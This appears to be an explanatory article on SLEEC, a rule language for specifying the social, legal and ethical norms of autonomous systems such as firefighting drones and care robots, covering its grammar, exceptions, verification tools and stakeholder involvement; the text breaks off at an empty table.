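# Domain-specific languages for the behavioural rules of autonomous systems, written with ethicists, lawyers and users

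## Rules for autonomous systems and the small languages they are written in

A rule language for autonomous systems is a small formal language for writing down how a machine, such as a care robot, a drone or a software agent, should behave towards the humans around it. The rules come from law, ethics, custom and ordinary consideration, and lawyers, ethicists and users are meant to read and help write them. The most developed such language is SLEEC, short for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. Groups at the University of York and the University of Toronto have led the work on it, which began in 2022.

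In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain the language with the example of an imaginary firefighting drone, based on published research. The drone uses a thermal camera to look for a fire at a warehouse, reports the location to a human operator and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. To report the fire, it sends video of the building, which will also show any bystanders nearby.

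The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *The Drone and Model Aircraft Code* (2026) says that anyone flying near a fire or other emergency must "respect and protect the privacy of anyone involved in the emergency". The Authority's *Protecting people's privacy (points 21 to 26)* adds that flyers should tell people before they start recording, which it says is easy at a family barbecue but less practical elsewhere. Both address ordinary flyers, not fire services. Organisations that record people from the air also have to find ways to inform them, and the data protection regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) / Drones*, suggests signs in the area or a notice on a website.

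An engineer cannot build a drone from these sentences, because they leave open how close a person must be to count as a bystander, whether a loud noise lets people know that a camera is running, how soon the noise must come, and whether the duty lapses when the building is on fire. A tester cannot check them either, because no observation of the drone would settle whether it had "respected" anybody. The same Code also includes an instruction to fly below 120 metres, which an engineer can implement as a limit and a tester can check with an altimeter. Privacy norms rarely take that form. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, make the same complaint about the international principles for AI from bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD, which name values like privacy, well-being and autonomy but give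 little help in applying them to a particular machine.

Suppose the engineer answers the questions alone and writes the program. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, contains a simple design of this sort. The drone enters a recording state, switches on the camera, looks for a person once a second and sounds an alarm if it finds one. In working software, these steps would be scattered among image recognition, timers and loudspeaker control, and a lawyer asked to approve them would have nothing they could read. Even a lawyer who could program would learn only what the drone does. They could not check this against what it ought to do, because the code doesn't state that separately.

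A rule language gives the two of them a text in common. One of the sample rules for the drone runs:

```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
```

The engineer can see which sensor and loudspeaker the rule needs, and the lawyer can see what the engineer has decided and object to it. The lawyer might say that an alarm is a poor way to tell people about a camera, or that two seconds is too long. Yaman and colleagues set a deadline because a late warning may come after the recording has already violated someone's privacy. Under another of their sample rules for the same situation, an alarm close to a person counts as antisocial, so the drone returns home instead. The exception is when the air is hotter than 35 °C, which suggests a fire nearby and lifts the restriction on filming. People can argue about these choices before anyone builds the drone.

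### The parts of a rule language

A domain-specific language is a formal language for one job. SQL, for example, is used for working with databases and little else, whereas Python is a general-purpose language in which a programmer can write almost any program. A rule language is for stating normative requirements, which come from social, legal, ethical or cultural norms and not from the system's task. Spraying water on the fire is part of the drone's task, while warning the bystanders is a normative requirement.

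Every formal language has a syntax, which determines which combinations of words are correct sentences. SLEEC's syntax allows a rule that forbids the drone to go home for five minutes, but not one with no time limit, since that would permanently disable the drone's return. A formal semantics then gives each correct sentence one mathematical meaning. In English, "within 2 seconds" may or may not include an alarm at exactly two seconds. The semantics for SLEEC in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) includes it.

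A rule's vocabulary comes from what the machine can sense or do. SLEEC divides this vocabulary into events and measures. An event happens at an instant. It may come from a person (`CameraStart`, when the operator turns on the camera), a component (`BatteryCritical`) or the drone itself (`SoundAlarm`, `GoHome`). A measure is a value that the machine can read at any time. `personNearby` is true or false, `temperature` is a number, and `windSpeed` takes one of three ordered values (light, moderate or strong). By convention, event names begin with a capital letter and measure names with a small one. Some measures come straight from a sensor, while others are inferred. A care robot, for example, might estimate a user's distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. Both kinds look the same in a rule, so a reader cannot tell from the wording how far to trust the value.

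The same vocabulary works for systems unlike a drone. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a sample rule that requires a system to explain an adaptation in its behaviour within two minutes of making it.

Feng and colleagues define the meaning of a rule using traces. A trace records one possible run of the system as a finite sequence of moments. Each moment has a time later than the one before, the set of events that happen then, and the value of every measure. A trace obeys a rule if, whenever the triggering event happens and the condition holds, the required response follows in time. The meaning of a set of rules is the set of all traces that obey every rule. Three short runs illustrate this for the camera rule.

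| At 0 seconds | Afterwards | Does the run obey the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera starts, person nearby | Alarm at 1 second | Yes |
| Camera starts, person nearby | Alarm at 3 seconds | No, the alarm is a second late |
| Camera starts, nobody nearby | A person walks up at 1 second; no alarm | Yes |

The last run may be surprising because the rule checks for a person only at the moment the camera starts, so somebody who arrives a second later gets no warning. A lawyer reading the English-looking text might well miss this, and once aware of it might want a further rule for late arrivals. An exact meaning lets people find out what they have agreed to, though it does not make the rule a good one.

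Stakeholders are people with expertise or an interest in how the system behaves, including lawyers, ethicists, clinicians, regulators, engineers and users. Yaman and colleagues developed SLEEC's syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. They strongly preferred the current wording to alternatives such as the if-then-else of ordinary programming, mainly because they found it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

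### Two programs that check rules

Once rules have an exact meaning, software can examine them. The SLEEC groups rely on two kinds of program for this, both much older than the language.

A model checker takes a model of a system, usually a set of states and the steps between them, and a property the system should have. It explores every state the model can reach. If some sequence of steps breaks the property, the checker prints that sequence as a counterexample. The York group used a model checker called FDR to check the simple drone design above, with its one-second check for people, against a rule that the drone must not go home for five minutes after it sounds the alarm. The rule is there because the operators may be standing at the home base. FDR returned a run in which the camera starts with a person nearby, one second passes, the alarm sounds, the battery runs low and the drone flies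 home. The designer had provided for a low battery and for bystanders, but not for both within a few moments. A tester might have flown the drone many times without meeting that combination.

Exhaustive search requires a finite model, so a measure such as temperature needs a fixed range of whole numbers. If the range is 0 to 40 degrees, the drone's three measures alone can take 2 × 3 × 41 = 246 combinations of values at any moment, and the checker must also handle events.

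A satisfiability checker takes a list of statements, with no model of a machine, and looks for a situation in which all of them are true. It shows the situation if it finds one, and can prove when none exists. Feng and colleagues give an example from a robot that helps people dress. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, provided that the user is not underdressed. Another forbids it to open them within 40 minutes of a request. If a dressed user asks at minute 0 and the robot opens the curtains at minute *t*, the first rule requires *t* to be between 0 and 30, but the second excludes every *t* between 0 and 40, so no *t* satisfies both. If the prohibition lasted only 20 minutes, the checker could return *t* = 25.

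If nobody ever asks for the curtains, the robot satisfies both rules without doing anything, so a checker given only the rules would find no problem. Feng and colleagues therefore add a statement that the triggering event, here the request, does occur, and look for a run that contains it and still obeys the rules.

### Where the SLEEC work came from

Researchers had been working on the ethics of machines well before 2022, and some had applied formal verification to it. Yaman and colleagues cite one robot controller that simulates the outcomes of its possible actions and uses a safety and ethics logic to choose among them. They found no notation for writing the norms as requirements. Requirements engineers had checked lists of requirements for consistency since the 1990s, but those lists dealt with functions and performance. Calinescu and colleagues argue that the field's ordinary methods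 cannot involve the necessary range of non-technical people, start from anything as abstract as a principle, or handle the subtle conflicts between norms.

In 2022, the York researchers published a method for stakeholders to turn principles such as privacy into natural-language rules for a particular machine. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) observed that someone had to translate these rules into a formal language before a computer could reason with them, and proposed a translation into classical logic. The York researchers developed the SLEEC language to meet this need, and it appeared in 2023 with its first tool, SLEECVAL. The tool turns rules into input for FDR and checks them in pairs for conflicts and redundancy.

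From 2023 the Toronto group, working with York, added a second kind of analysis, using a satisfiability checker that examines a whole set of rules together. The checker can also detect when the rules fail to prevent some harm or forbid something the machine is meant to do. Feng and colleagues tried the approach on 233 rules from nine case studies. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes the resulting tool, in which stakeholders write rules, choose a check and receive a diagnosis that highlights the cause of any fault.

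In 2026 Calinescu and colleagues combined the pieces into a five-stage process that runs from listing a machine's capabilities to verifying the finished design. The process can end in cancelling the project. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) extends the work to machines already in operation.

### Three demands on one language

A rule language must be expressive enough to capture the norms people care about, readable by non-engineers, and checkable by a machine. Each demand is manageable alone, and most of the difficulty comes from meeting all three together.

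Norms have exceptions, and a language that cannot express them would be useless for the drone, which should sound its alarm near some people but not others, and perhaps film freely once there is a fire. But each exception gives readers one more thing to keep in mind. Yaman and colleagues concede that when a rule combines several exceptions with deadlines, its meaning "can be rather subtle", and that rules can interact in unexpected ways.

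Rules that are easy for people to read can also be hard for programs to check. People like "unless" for exceptions, but it allows many ways of writing the same rule, which complicates analysis, so Feng and colleagues first rewrite each rule in a flatter form without it. The lawyer approves one version and the program checks another, so the result depends on how accurate the translation is. In the York case studies, the experts also had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with a number, a decision the vague phrase had let them put off. They also found that they could not require two events in a single response.

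The more a language can express, the harder its rules may be to check, and sometimes just using larger numbers in the rules makes checking much slower. Yaman and colleagues timed their checks on 21 rules for a dressing robot. With the deadlines the experts had chosen, the search for conflicts and redundancies took at most 2,300 seconds, or about 38 minutes. When the researchers made every deadline eight times as long and changed nothing else, the search for redundant rules did not finish within its six-hour limit.

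## How a rule is written: triggers, responses, deadlines and exceptions

A SLEEC document has two parts. The definitions block lists what the machine can sense and do. The rules block then states what the machine must or must not do, using the names in that list. A short definitions block for the firefighting drone, adapted from Yaman and colleagues, looks like this:

```
def_start
  event CameraStart
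  measure temperature: numeric
  measure personNearby: boolean
  measure windSpeed: scale(light, moderate, strong)
  constant ALARM_DEADLINE
def_end
```

The type of a measure determines how a rule can use it. A boolean measure can be a condition by itself. A numeric measure can be compared with a number, as in `temperature > 35`. The values of a scale are words in a fixed order, so `windSpeed > light` is true in moderate and strong winds. Scales suit things that people can rank more easily than they can measure. For example, the York group's rules for a dressing robot include the condition `userDistressed > medium`. A psychologist and a lawyer can agree on that condition without choosing a number, although an engineer still has to decide which sensor readings count as high distress.

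A constant is a fixed setting of the system, such as `ALARM_DEADLINE`, the time the drone has to sound its alarm. The writers can leave a constant's value open until installation, because the right value may depend on the hardware, the surroundings or the user's preferences. But a model checker needs a number, and Yaman and colleagues use 3 in their example. A result for 3 may not hold for the value the installer picks.

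### The grammar of a rule

The grammar fits into a few lines. This is a compact version of the part that covers rules:

```
rule        ::=  name when trigger then response
trigger     ::=  event [and condition]
response    ::=  constraint [defeaters]
              |  { constraint [defeaters] }
constraint  ::=  event [within time [otherwise response]]
              |  not event within time
defeaters   ::=  one or more of:  unless condition [then response]
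```

The sign `::=` means "consists of", a vertical bar separates alternatives, and anything in square brackets is optional. Curly brackets are part of the rule itself. A time is a number with a unit, from seconds to days. A defeater is an exception and always begins with `unless`.

A trigger contains exactly one event, and conditions can refer only to measures. The drone's rules can therefore include the exception "unless the alarm has already sounded" only if an engineer supplies a measure that keeps track of past alarms. A response can contain further responses after `otherwise` and after `unless ... then`, so a fallback or an exception can have its own deadline, fallback and exceptions. The grammar does not limit how deep this nesting can go.

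The word `and` can mislead. An early set of drone rules, from Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, includes this one:

```
when BatteryCritical and temperature > 35 or personDetected
then SoundAlarm
```

In SLEEC the trigger has to be an event, and everything after the first `and` is a single condition. The alarm is therefore due only when the battery becomes critical and either the air is hot or the drone detects a person. Most programmers would instead group the first two items together, and expect an alarm whenever the drone detects a person, whatever the state of the battery.

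The editor in the York group's toolkit flags syntax and type errors (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024, *Toolkit for specification, validation and verification*). It cannot detect when a rule is valid SLEEC but means something its writer did not intend.

### Building a rule in four steps

The simplest rule about the drone's camera has one event on each side:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
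```

This rule requires an alarm every time the operator starts the camera, even over an empty yard. It sets no deadline, so under Yaman and colleagues' definition the alarm could sound an hour later. Feng and colleagues analyse a flattened form of the language and treat a missing time limit as zero, which would require the alarm immediately. Rule writers can avoid this ambiguity by always giving a deadline.

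The next step is to add a condition:

```
when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm
```

Now the drone has to sound the alarm only if there is somebody to warn. A deadline turns this into the rule that the lawyer and the engineer discussed earlier:

```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
```

The version without a deadline is now unnecessary, since a drone that sounds its alarm within two seconds obeys both.

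Yaman and colleagues point out that the drone may be unable to meet the deadline. Its loudspeaker may be broken, or another rule may forbid an alarm so close to a person. They therefore add a fallback:

```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
otherwise GoHome
```

If two seconds pass without an alarm, the drone must return to base. This fallback makes the rule more practical but weaker. The rule doesn't require the drone to try to sound the alarm, so a drone with a working loudspeaker could stay silent for two seconds, fly home and still obey. `GoHome` also has no deadline, so a drone that missed the first deadline could put off its return indefinitely without breaking the rule. Writing `otherwise GoHome within 10 seconds` would prevent that.

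The clock for a fallback starts when the first deadline expires, not when the rule is triggered. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a robot that must examine a patient within 30 minutes or, failing that, visit the patient within 5 minutes. The visit may therefore come as late as 35 minutes after the trigger. Similarly, the drone with a ten-second fallback may head home as late as 12 seconds after the camera starts.

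### Why a prohibition needs a time limit

A rule can also forbid an event:

```
when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes
```

`within` works differently when the response is negated. An alarm "within 2 seconds" may come at any moment in those two seconds, but "not GoHome within 5 minutes" rules out a return for the whole five minutes. After that, the drone may go home but does not have to.

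The grammar makes the time limit optional for a requirement and compulsory for a prohibition. A requirement can end without one, because it ends when the machine does what is required, and the rule is then ready for its next trigger. No action completes a prohibition, so only the time limit can end it.

The York group's first tool, from early 2023, did accept prohibitions without a limit. One of the sample rules that Getir Yaman and colleagues used to test it was:

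```
when OpenCurtainsRequested and userUndressed
then not CurtainsOpened
```

Taken literally, this would keep the curtains closed permanently after a single request from an undressed user, even once the user was dressed. The grammar that Yaman and colleagues published a few months later requires a time limit. The rule's writers must then choose a number of minutes, though they probably mean "until the user is dressed", which the grammar cannot state directly.

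### Exceptions and their order

A defeater can cancel a response or replace it with another. The drone's fourth sample rule, Rule4, does both:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then GoHome
unless temperature > 35
```

The response depends on both measures at the moment the camera starts. The last `unless` whose condition is true determines the response and overrides everything above it. If no condition is true, the original response applies. The table compares this with another way of reading the same words in English.

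| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | What SLEEC requires | If the second "unless" applies only to going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing | Sound the alarm |

The SLEEC reading and the ordinary English reading differ when the air is hot and nobody is near. In SLEEC, the heat cancels the whole rule, including the alarm. An English reader might well take the last line as an exception only to the line above it, and read the two together as "go home if there is a person, unless there is a fire." On that reading, the heat makes no difference when nobody is near, and the alarm is still due.

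"Nothing" means that the rule makes no demand, so the drone may still sound its alarm. Troquard and colleagues defend this reading with the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". People tend to infer that she will be absent if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add without contradiction that she may then attend remotely. The sentence therefore suggests her absence, but that is not part of its meaning. A lawyer who wants to forbid the alarm near a fire has to write the prohibition explicitly.

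Researchers have already read Rule4 in both ways. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) turns the York paper's rule into a program that determines what the drone must do during operation. It follows Troquard and colleagues, who place each exception inside the one before it and mention the alternative grouping only in a footnote. In the resulting program, heat matters only if a person is also nearby, so a drone that films a hot, deserted building must sound the alarm. The York reading permits the alarm in this case but doesn't require it, so a silent drone would satisfy that reading but break the rule as programmed.

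The standard examples do not show this difference. In the curtain rule that Troquard and colleagues analyse, the robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Both readings always give the same answer here because the last exception restores the original response. Disagreement becomes more likely as a rule gains exceptions. If every exception has a different response and the conditions can vary independently, the readings can disagree in one of the four combinations of conditions with two exceptions, four of eight with three, and eleven of sixteen with four.

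The order of exceptions can cause mistakes even among people who agree on how to read them. In a rule given by Yaman and colleagues, a robot normally has two minutes to finish dressing someone. The first exception cuts this to 90 seconds if the room is below 19 °C, and the second cuts it to 60 seconds if the room is below 17 °C.

At 15 °C both conditions are true, and the last one sets the limit at 60 seconds. If the writer swapped the two exceptions, the limit at 15 °C would be 90 seconds. The 60-second limit would never apply, because every room below 17 °C is also below 19 °C. Programmers could easily make this swap because they are used to if-then-else chains, where the first true condition applies and the coldest case has to come first.

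*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces "unless" with such a chain to avoid ambiguity. Rule4 in that style would run: if the temperature is above 35, do nothing in particular; else if a person is nearby, go home; else sound the alarm. This version is clear about what to do in a hot, deserted building, but it starts with the rarest situation and reaches the ordinary duty last, whereas Rule4 states the duty first and then qualifies it. The experts who helped to design SLEEC preferred "unless" for its readability, so SLEEC keeps the order they found easier to follow, at some risk of misreading.

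### Grouping with curly brackets

Writers who want the other reading of Rule4 can ask for it with curly brackets, which show what an exception belongs to:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then { GoHome unless temperature > 35 }
```

The heat now cancels only the return home, so the drone must sound its alarm over a hot, deserted building. Without brackets, the printed grammar alone would allow either grouping, but Yaman and colleagues' formal definition of Rule4 specifies which one applies.

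Brackets make a larger difference in a rule that the experts wrote for the dressing robot:

```
when DressingAbandoned then
  { RetryAgreed within 2 minutes
    otherwise { SupportCalled unless not assentToSupportCalls } }
```

If the robot gives up on dressing the user, the two have two minutes to agree to try again. If they don't, the robot calls for support, provided the user has assented to such calls. The inner brackets apply the assent condition only to the call. If the exception covered the whole response, a user who had refused support calls would also lose the second attempt at getting dressed. The phrase `unless not` is awkward, but it makes calling for support the default and lack of assent the exception.

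### Conditions, exceptions and fallbacks

A condition in the trigger and an `unless` without a response do the same job. Feng and colleagues show this with a rule for opening curtains:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
unless underDressed
```

They rewrite it as:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

The two versions differ only in emphasis. The first presents opening the curtains as the norm and being undressed as a reason to depart from it, while the second doesn't separate the norm from the exception.

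An exception that brings its own response does more than a condition can, and replacing it takes a second rule. The requirements in Rule4 would become:

```
when CameraStart and (not personNearby and temperature <= 35)
then SoundAlarm

when CameraStart and (personNearby and temperature <= 35)
then GoHome
```

Writing the rules this way makes it clear that the alarm depends on the temperature, but the writer has to repeat the heat condition in both rules and remember to change it in both.

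A fallback, introduced by `otherwise`, applies when the machine has failed to do what the rule requires. An exception, introduced by `unless`, depends on the situation instead. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, an exception applies if its condition is true when the rule is triggered. The broken loudspeaker is a case for `otherwise`, because the alarm was the right response but did not sound. If an alarm would be wrong because a person is too close, `unless` fits better. The drone can then turn for home at once, while with `otherwise` it could go on filming for two seconds before it had to leave.

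*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, from another group, adjusts these tools. Its wording is closer to ordinary English, with "unless ... in which case". It also adds `AFTER`, which delays a response by a set time, and scopes, such as "hospital" or "night-time", which limit a whole group of rules to one setting so that the writer doesn't have to repeat the condition in each rule.

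### Exceptions in philosophy

Philosophers call reasoning defeasible when new information can overturn a conclusion without showing that any premise was false. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, though Tweety is still a bird. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), which Yaman and colleagues cite as a source for the language, applies this idea to reasons for action. A reason supports a conclusion by default, until something defeats it, such as a stronger opposing reason. For example, a camera recording a bystander is a reason to sound an alarm, but a fire may defeat that reason.

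Yaman and colleagues also cite the philosopher John Brunero's point that circumstances can either outweigh a constraint or disable it. A fire might outweigh the bystander's privacy, which would still count for something, or it might mean that privacy is not at stake at all. The difference may matter a good deal to an ethicist, but in SLEEC both are written as `unless temperature > 35`, so the writers would have to record their reasoning elsewhere.

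SLEEC uses only part of the philosophical idea. Horty's theory can rank separate reasons against each other, while SLEEC orders exceptions only within a single rule. A SLEEC program also never has to take back a conclusion, as the person thinking about Tweety does. Every measure has a value whenever a rule needs it, so the program can check them all before selecting a response. This is why Troquard and colleagues can translate the rules into classical logic, in which further information never removes a conclusion, and why Feng and colleagues can rewrite them without "unless". However, someone has to think of every exception beforehand. A human operator who saw that the alarm was frightening a horse towards the fire would switch it off, but the drone's rules would still require the alarm.

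## How ethicists, lawyers and users take part

A SLEEC rule contains only the exceptions that its writers thought of, so it matters who the writers are and how they work. In the York researchers' 2022 method, the writers start with broad principles and turn them into rules in ordinary English, which someone then translates into SLEEC. The researchers worked through the method for a robot that helps people get dressed at home, and presented the result as a proof of concept. They want a wide range of people to take part, including users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, lawyers, ethicists and community leaders.

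### From principles to rules

The method relies on the engineers to explain what the robot can do. The dressing robot can handle clothes, see and hear the user, speak, open and close the curtains, and call a support team. The user also wears a smart watch that can detect a fall. These capabilities limit which rules are worth writing, since a rule about distress is useless if the robot has no way to detect it.

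The stakeholders choose the principles that matter for this robot in this setting. They can draw on moral philosophy, law, professional codes, AI guidelines, religious texts and local custom. The York researchers begin with the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs and avoiding harm. The list suits the method because Ross did not rank the duties, and the stakeholders decide which matters more in each situation. For the dressing robot, the principles include autonomy, privacy and non-maleficence (avoiding harm).

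A robot cannot detect "autonomy", so the stakeholders look for proxies, which are concrete stand-ins that it can detect or act on. In the example, they find two for each of three principles: the user's assent and instructions for autonomy, physical and psychological well-being for non-maleficence, and, for privacy, respecting someone who is undressed and handling personal data properly. These proxies may not capture the values behind them.

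Stakeholders and engineers then ask which proxies each capability could affect. The answer can depend on the hardware, since a motion sensor that uses a camera threatens privacy more than an infrared one. Health professionals link the robot's voice to psychological well-being, because it can reassure the user. Each link suggests a possible rule. For example, the link between speech recognition and the user's instructions leads to a first draft in which the robot opens the curtains when the user asks.

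Next, the stakeholders and specialists such as lawyers look for ways in which following the draft could harm someone or break a norm. They may use formal aids such as a data protection impact assessment. When they find a clash, they judge which principle matters more in that situation and write an exception. The exception can cause trouble of its own, so they examine the rule again. The curtain rule goes through three versions:

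| Version | Problem with it |
|---|---|
| Open the curtains when the user asks | The user may be undressed, and people outside could see in |
| As above, unless the user is undressed, in which case refuse and explain why | The refusal may badly upset the user |
| As above, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case open them | The user loses privacy, which the stakeholders accept to avoid the distress |

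The researchers mention another possible exception, for when the lights are off at night and the user's privacy is not at risk. A human carer would probably offer the user a dressing gown before exposing them to the street, but the rule will include that option only if someone at the meeting suggests it.

The method has no fixed end, and people stop when another round seems unlikely to improve the rule. In 2026 Calinescu and colleagues still listed formal stopping criteria among the field's open problems. They cited Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance.

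### The method within a larger process

Calinescu and colleagues make this method the second stage of their five-stage process for developing an AI agent.

| Stage | Main work | Part played by non-engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | List what the agent can sense and do | Learn about the capabilities from use cases written for them |
| 2. Elicitation | Turn principles into rules | Choose principles and proxies, and help write the rules |
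| 3. Rule-set checks | Use software to find conflicts, redundancies and gaps | Help decide how to repair them |
| 4. Implementation | Build the rules into the agent's training data and its controls | No set role |
| 5. Verification | Check the agent's design against the rules | No set role |

The non-engineers largely drop out after the third stage. This is awkward because the fourth stage includes connecting a word like "assent" to particular outcomes of a conversation with the robot. An ethicist who had argued for asking for the user's assent would presumably want a say in which replies count as assent.

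At any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. If they still cannot complete a stage, the project stops. The stakeholders may not agree on the rules, or the rules may require a capability that is too expensive or does not exist. The agent may also be of little use once the designers have removed the capabilities that caused problems. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancellation as a good outcome because it prevents a machine that could violate norms, and because it may reveal gaps in regulation. They give no example of a project that ended this way and do not say who would have the authority to end one. A company that had already paid for a prototype would have strong reasons to keep revising the rules instead.

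### A rule for someone who has fallen

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the process with a prototype robot from the ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction). The robot helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona helped the project define two use cases. In the first, the robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and giving reminders about each step. In the second, it calls emergency support if it finds the user lying on the floor or if there is a fire.

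This is the clearest case of users taking part in the SLEEC work, although Calinescu and colleagues give it only a sentence and do not say how many people were involved. The users' involvement concerned the robot's purpose, and several capabilities that the rules depend on came later, from research into the norms the robot should follow. For example, the principle of beneficence (doing good) suggested that the robot should tell a forgetful user when it is time to eat. Respect for autonomy suggested that it should first check whether the user is busy and, if so, remind them later.

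Rule R3, on calling for help after a fall, comes from a similar pair of principles. Non-maleficence gives the basic duty. A robot that can tell when someone has fallen should also be able to get help, so it needs the events `HumanOnFloor` and `CallEmergencySupport`. The first draft gives the robot four minutes to make the call:

```
when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

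Autonomy gives a reason against calling every time. Some people who have slipped would rather get up by themselves than have strangers come into their home. The stakeholders chose assent as the proxy for autonomy, and the engineers can connect it to the robot's speech recognition through a measure called `humanAssents`. The draft becomes R3 once the writers add an exception to the end of it:

```
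unless not humanAssents
then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

R3 requires the robot to call within four minutes if the user assents, and forbids it to call during that time if the user doesn't. Afterwards the robot may call but does not have to, so R3 doesn't specify what should happen to someone with a broken hip who has refused help and is still on the floor. In the curtain rule, high distress overrides the earlier exception, but R3 has no similar override for a serious injury.

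The wording also determines how the system treats a user who does not respond. R3 forbids the call unless the user has assented, so it forbids a call for someone who is unconscious. The team finds this fault through the checks in the third stage and then repairs it. A rule that forbade the call only after a refusal would have avoided the fault.

Calinescu and colleagues say that "stakeholders" chose assent as the proxy, but not who those stakeholders were. They trace the `humanAssents` capability to general frameworks for AI, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and European data protection law. They do not report asking the people in Barcelona whether they would want a robot to wait for their assent after a fall. Those people might have had strong views, since cognitive impairment can affect how well a person judges whether they need help.

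### Helping to design the language

Helping to design a rule language has a wider effect than writing a rule for one machine, because the design affects what rules people can write for every machine that uses the language and how easily others can read them. SLEEC's developers say that non-engineers both wrote rules and helped design the language. Calinescu and colleagues describe it as "co-defined" with technical and non-technical stakeholders. An earlier account from York mentions people from health and social care as well as ethicists and lawyers.

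The developers have published little about this collaboration, and do not say how many people took part or how they were consulted. They attribute only one choice in the language's design to stakeholders, the word "unless". Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) say in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* that they could have written exceptions as ordinary conditions, but chose "unless" on the stakeholders' recommendation.

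From Yaman and colleagues' description, the stakeholders seem to have chosen "unless" from options the team considered rather than invented it. Their preference is useful evidence of what non-engineers like to read, but it does not show that they read "unless" correctly. Two research groups interpreted the drone's Rule4 differently because of that word.

The most specific account of a non-engineer shaping the notation is in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, which describes a later extension of SLEEC. In SLEEC itself, capabilities are just names, so a checking program cannot infer that a door cannot open and close at the same moment. The extension adds relations for stating such facts, and a philosopher who specialised in common-sense knowledge helped choose the terms for them. Most are everyday words, such as "equal", "opposite" and "forbids". Where no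 everyday word would do, the team used technical terms such as "mutually exclusive", which is familiar in both law and computer science.

The results are mixed. One example reads `DrinkWater hypernym DrinkLiquid`, meaning that anyone who drinks water is drinking a liquid. In linguistics, "liquid" is the hypernym of "water", so a reader who knows the word could easily read the line backwards. The paper is inconsistent even about the familiar phrase `happensBefore`. In its example, closing a door comes before locking it, but its written definition puts the two events in the opposite order.

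Catala, a language for turning statutes into programs, is a useful comparison. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced it in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021). A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each provision beside it, so a lawyer and a programmer can work through it together. The lawyer explains what each provision means and compares the code with the original wording. The language also follows the way statutes are drafted, with a general rule and then exceptions, which may be in a different part of the law. The team tried Catala on a section of US income tax law and on French family benefits, and found a bug in the official implementation of the French benefits.

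Lawyers who work with Catala have an easier job in one respect, because a legislature has already decided the rule. If they disagree with a programmer about an exception, they can check the statute. The people who write SLEEC rules often have to decide what the norm should be as well as how to express it. SLEEC's grammar also has no place to record a rule's source or the reasons for it. Someone reviewing R3 later would see that assent matters, but not which principle it stands for or who chose it.

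### When values conflict

People can agree on all the facts about a robot and still want different rules. A daughter may want the robot to call for help whenever her father falls, while he would rather wait on the floor than have paramedics in his flat. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* has a similar example, in which one rule requires a system to notify a caregiver and another blocks the notification to protect the user's autonomy and privacy.

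The York researchers did not expect discussion to remove every such disagreement, and warned that it may uncover deeper ones. They argued that discussion still makes the resulting rules more legitimate, and that people who cannot agree on a principle may agree on a policy for proceeding without agreement. This seems right, but the method relies on stakeholders to judge which principle matters more and has no procedure, such as a vote, for combining their judgements into one. Calinescu and colleagues say the field still needs methods for negotiating an agreed order of values.

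Townsend and colleagues propose a more structured approach, using a diagram called a decision ladder, which psychologists and engineers use to map how people make decisions at work. The left side goes up from an alert, through gathering information, to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, someone compares the options with the goals. The right side goes down from the chosen option to the tasks and actions that carry it out. Townsend and colleagues assign the lower steps to the robot and the top to people, who rank the goals in advance.

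Their example is a care robot whose user refuses medication. A timer goes off, the robot reminds the user, the user refuses, and the robot checks whether the medication is critical. For critical medication such as insulin, preventing harm comes first. For something like a vitamin tablet, the user's autonomy does. Townsend and colleagues add branches for urgency and repeated refusals, write the results as English rules, and translate these into SLEEC. The translation changes several of them:

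| Medication | Situation | English rule | SLEEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
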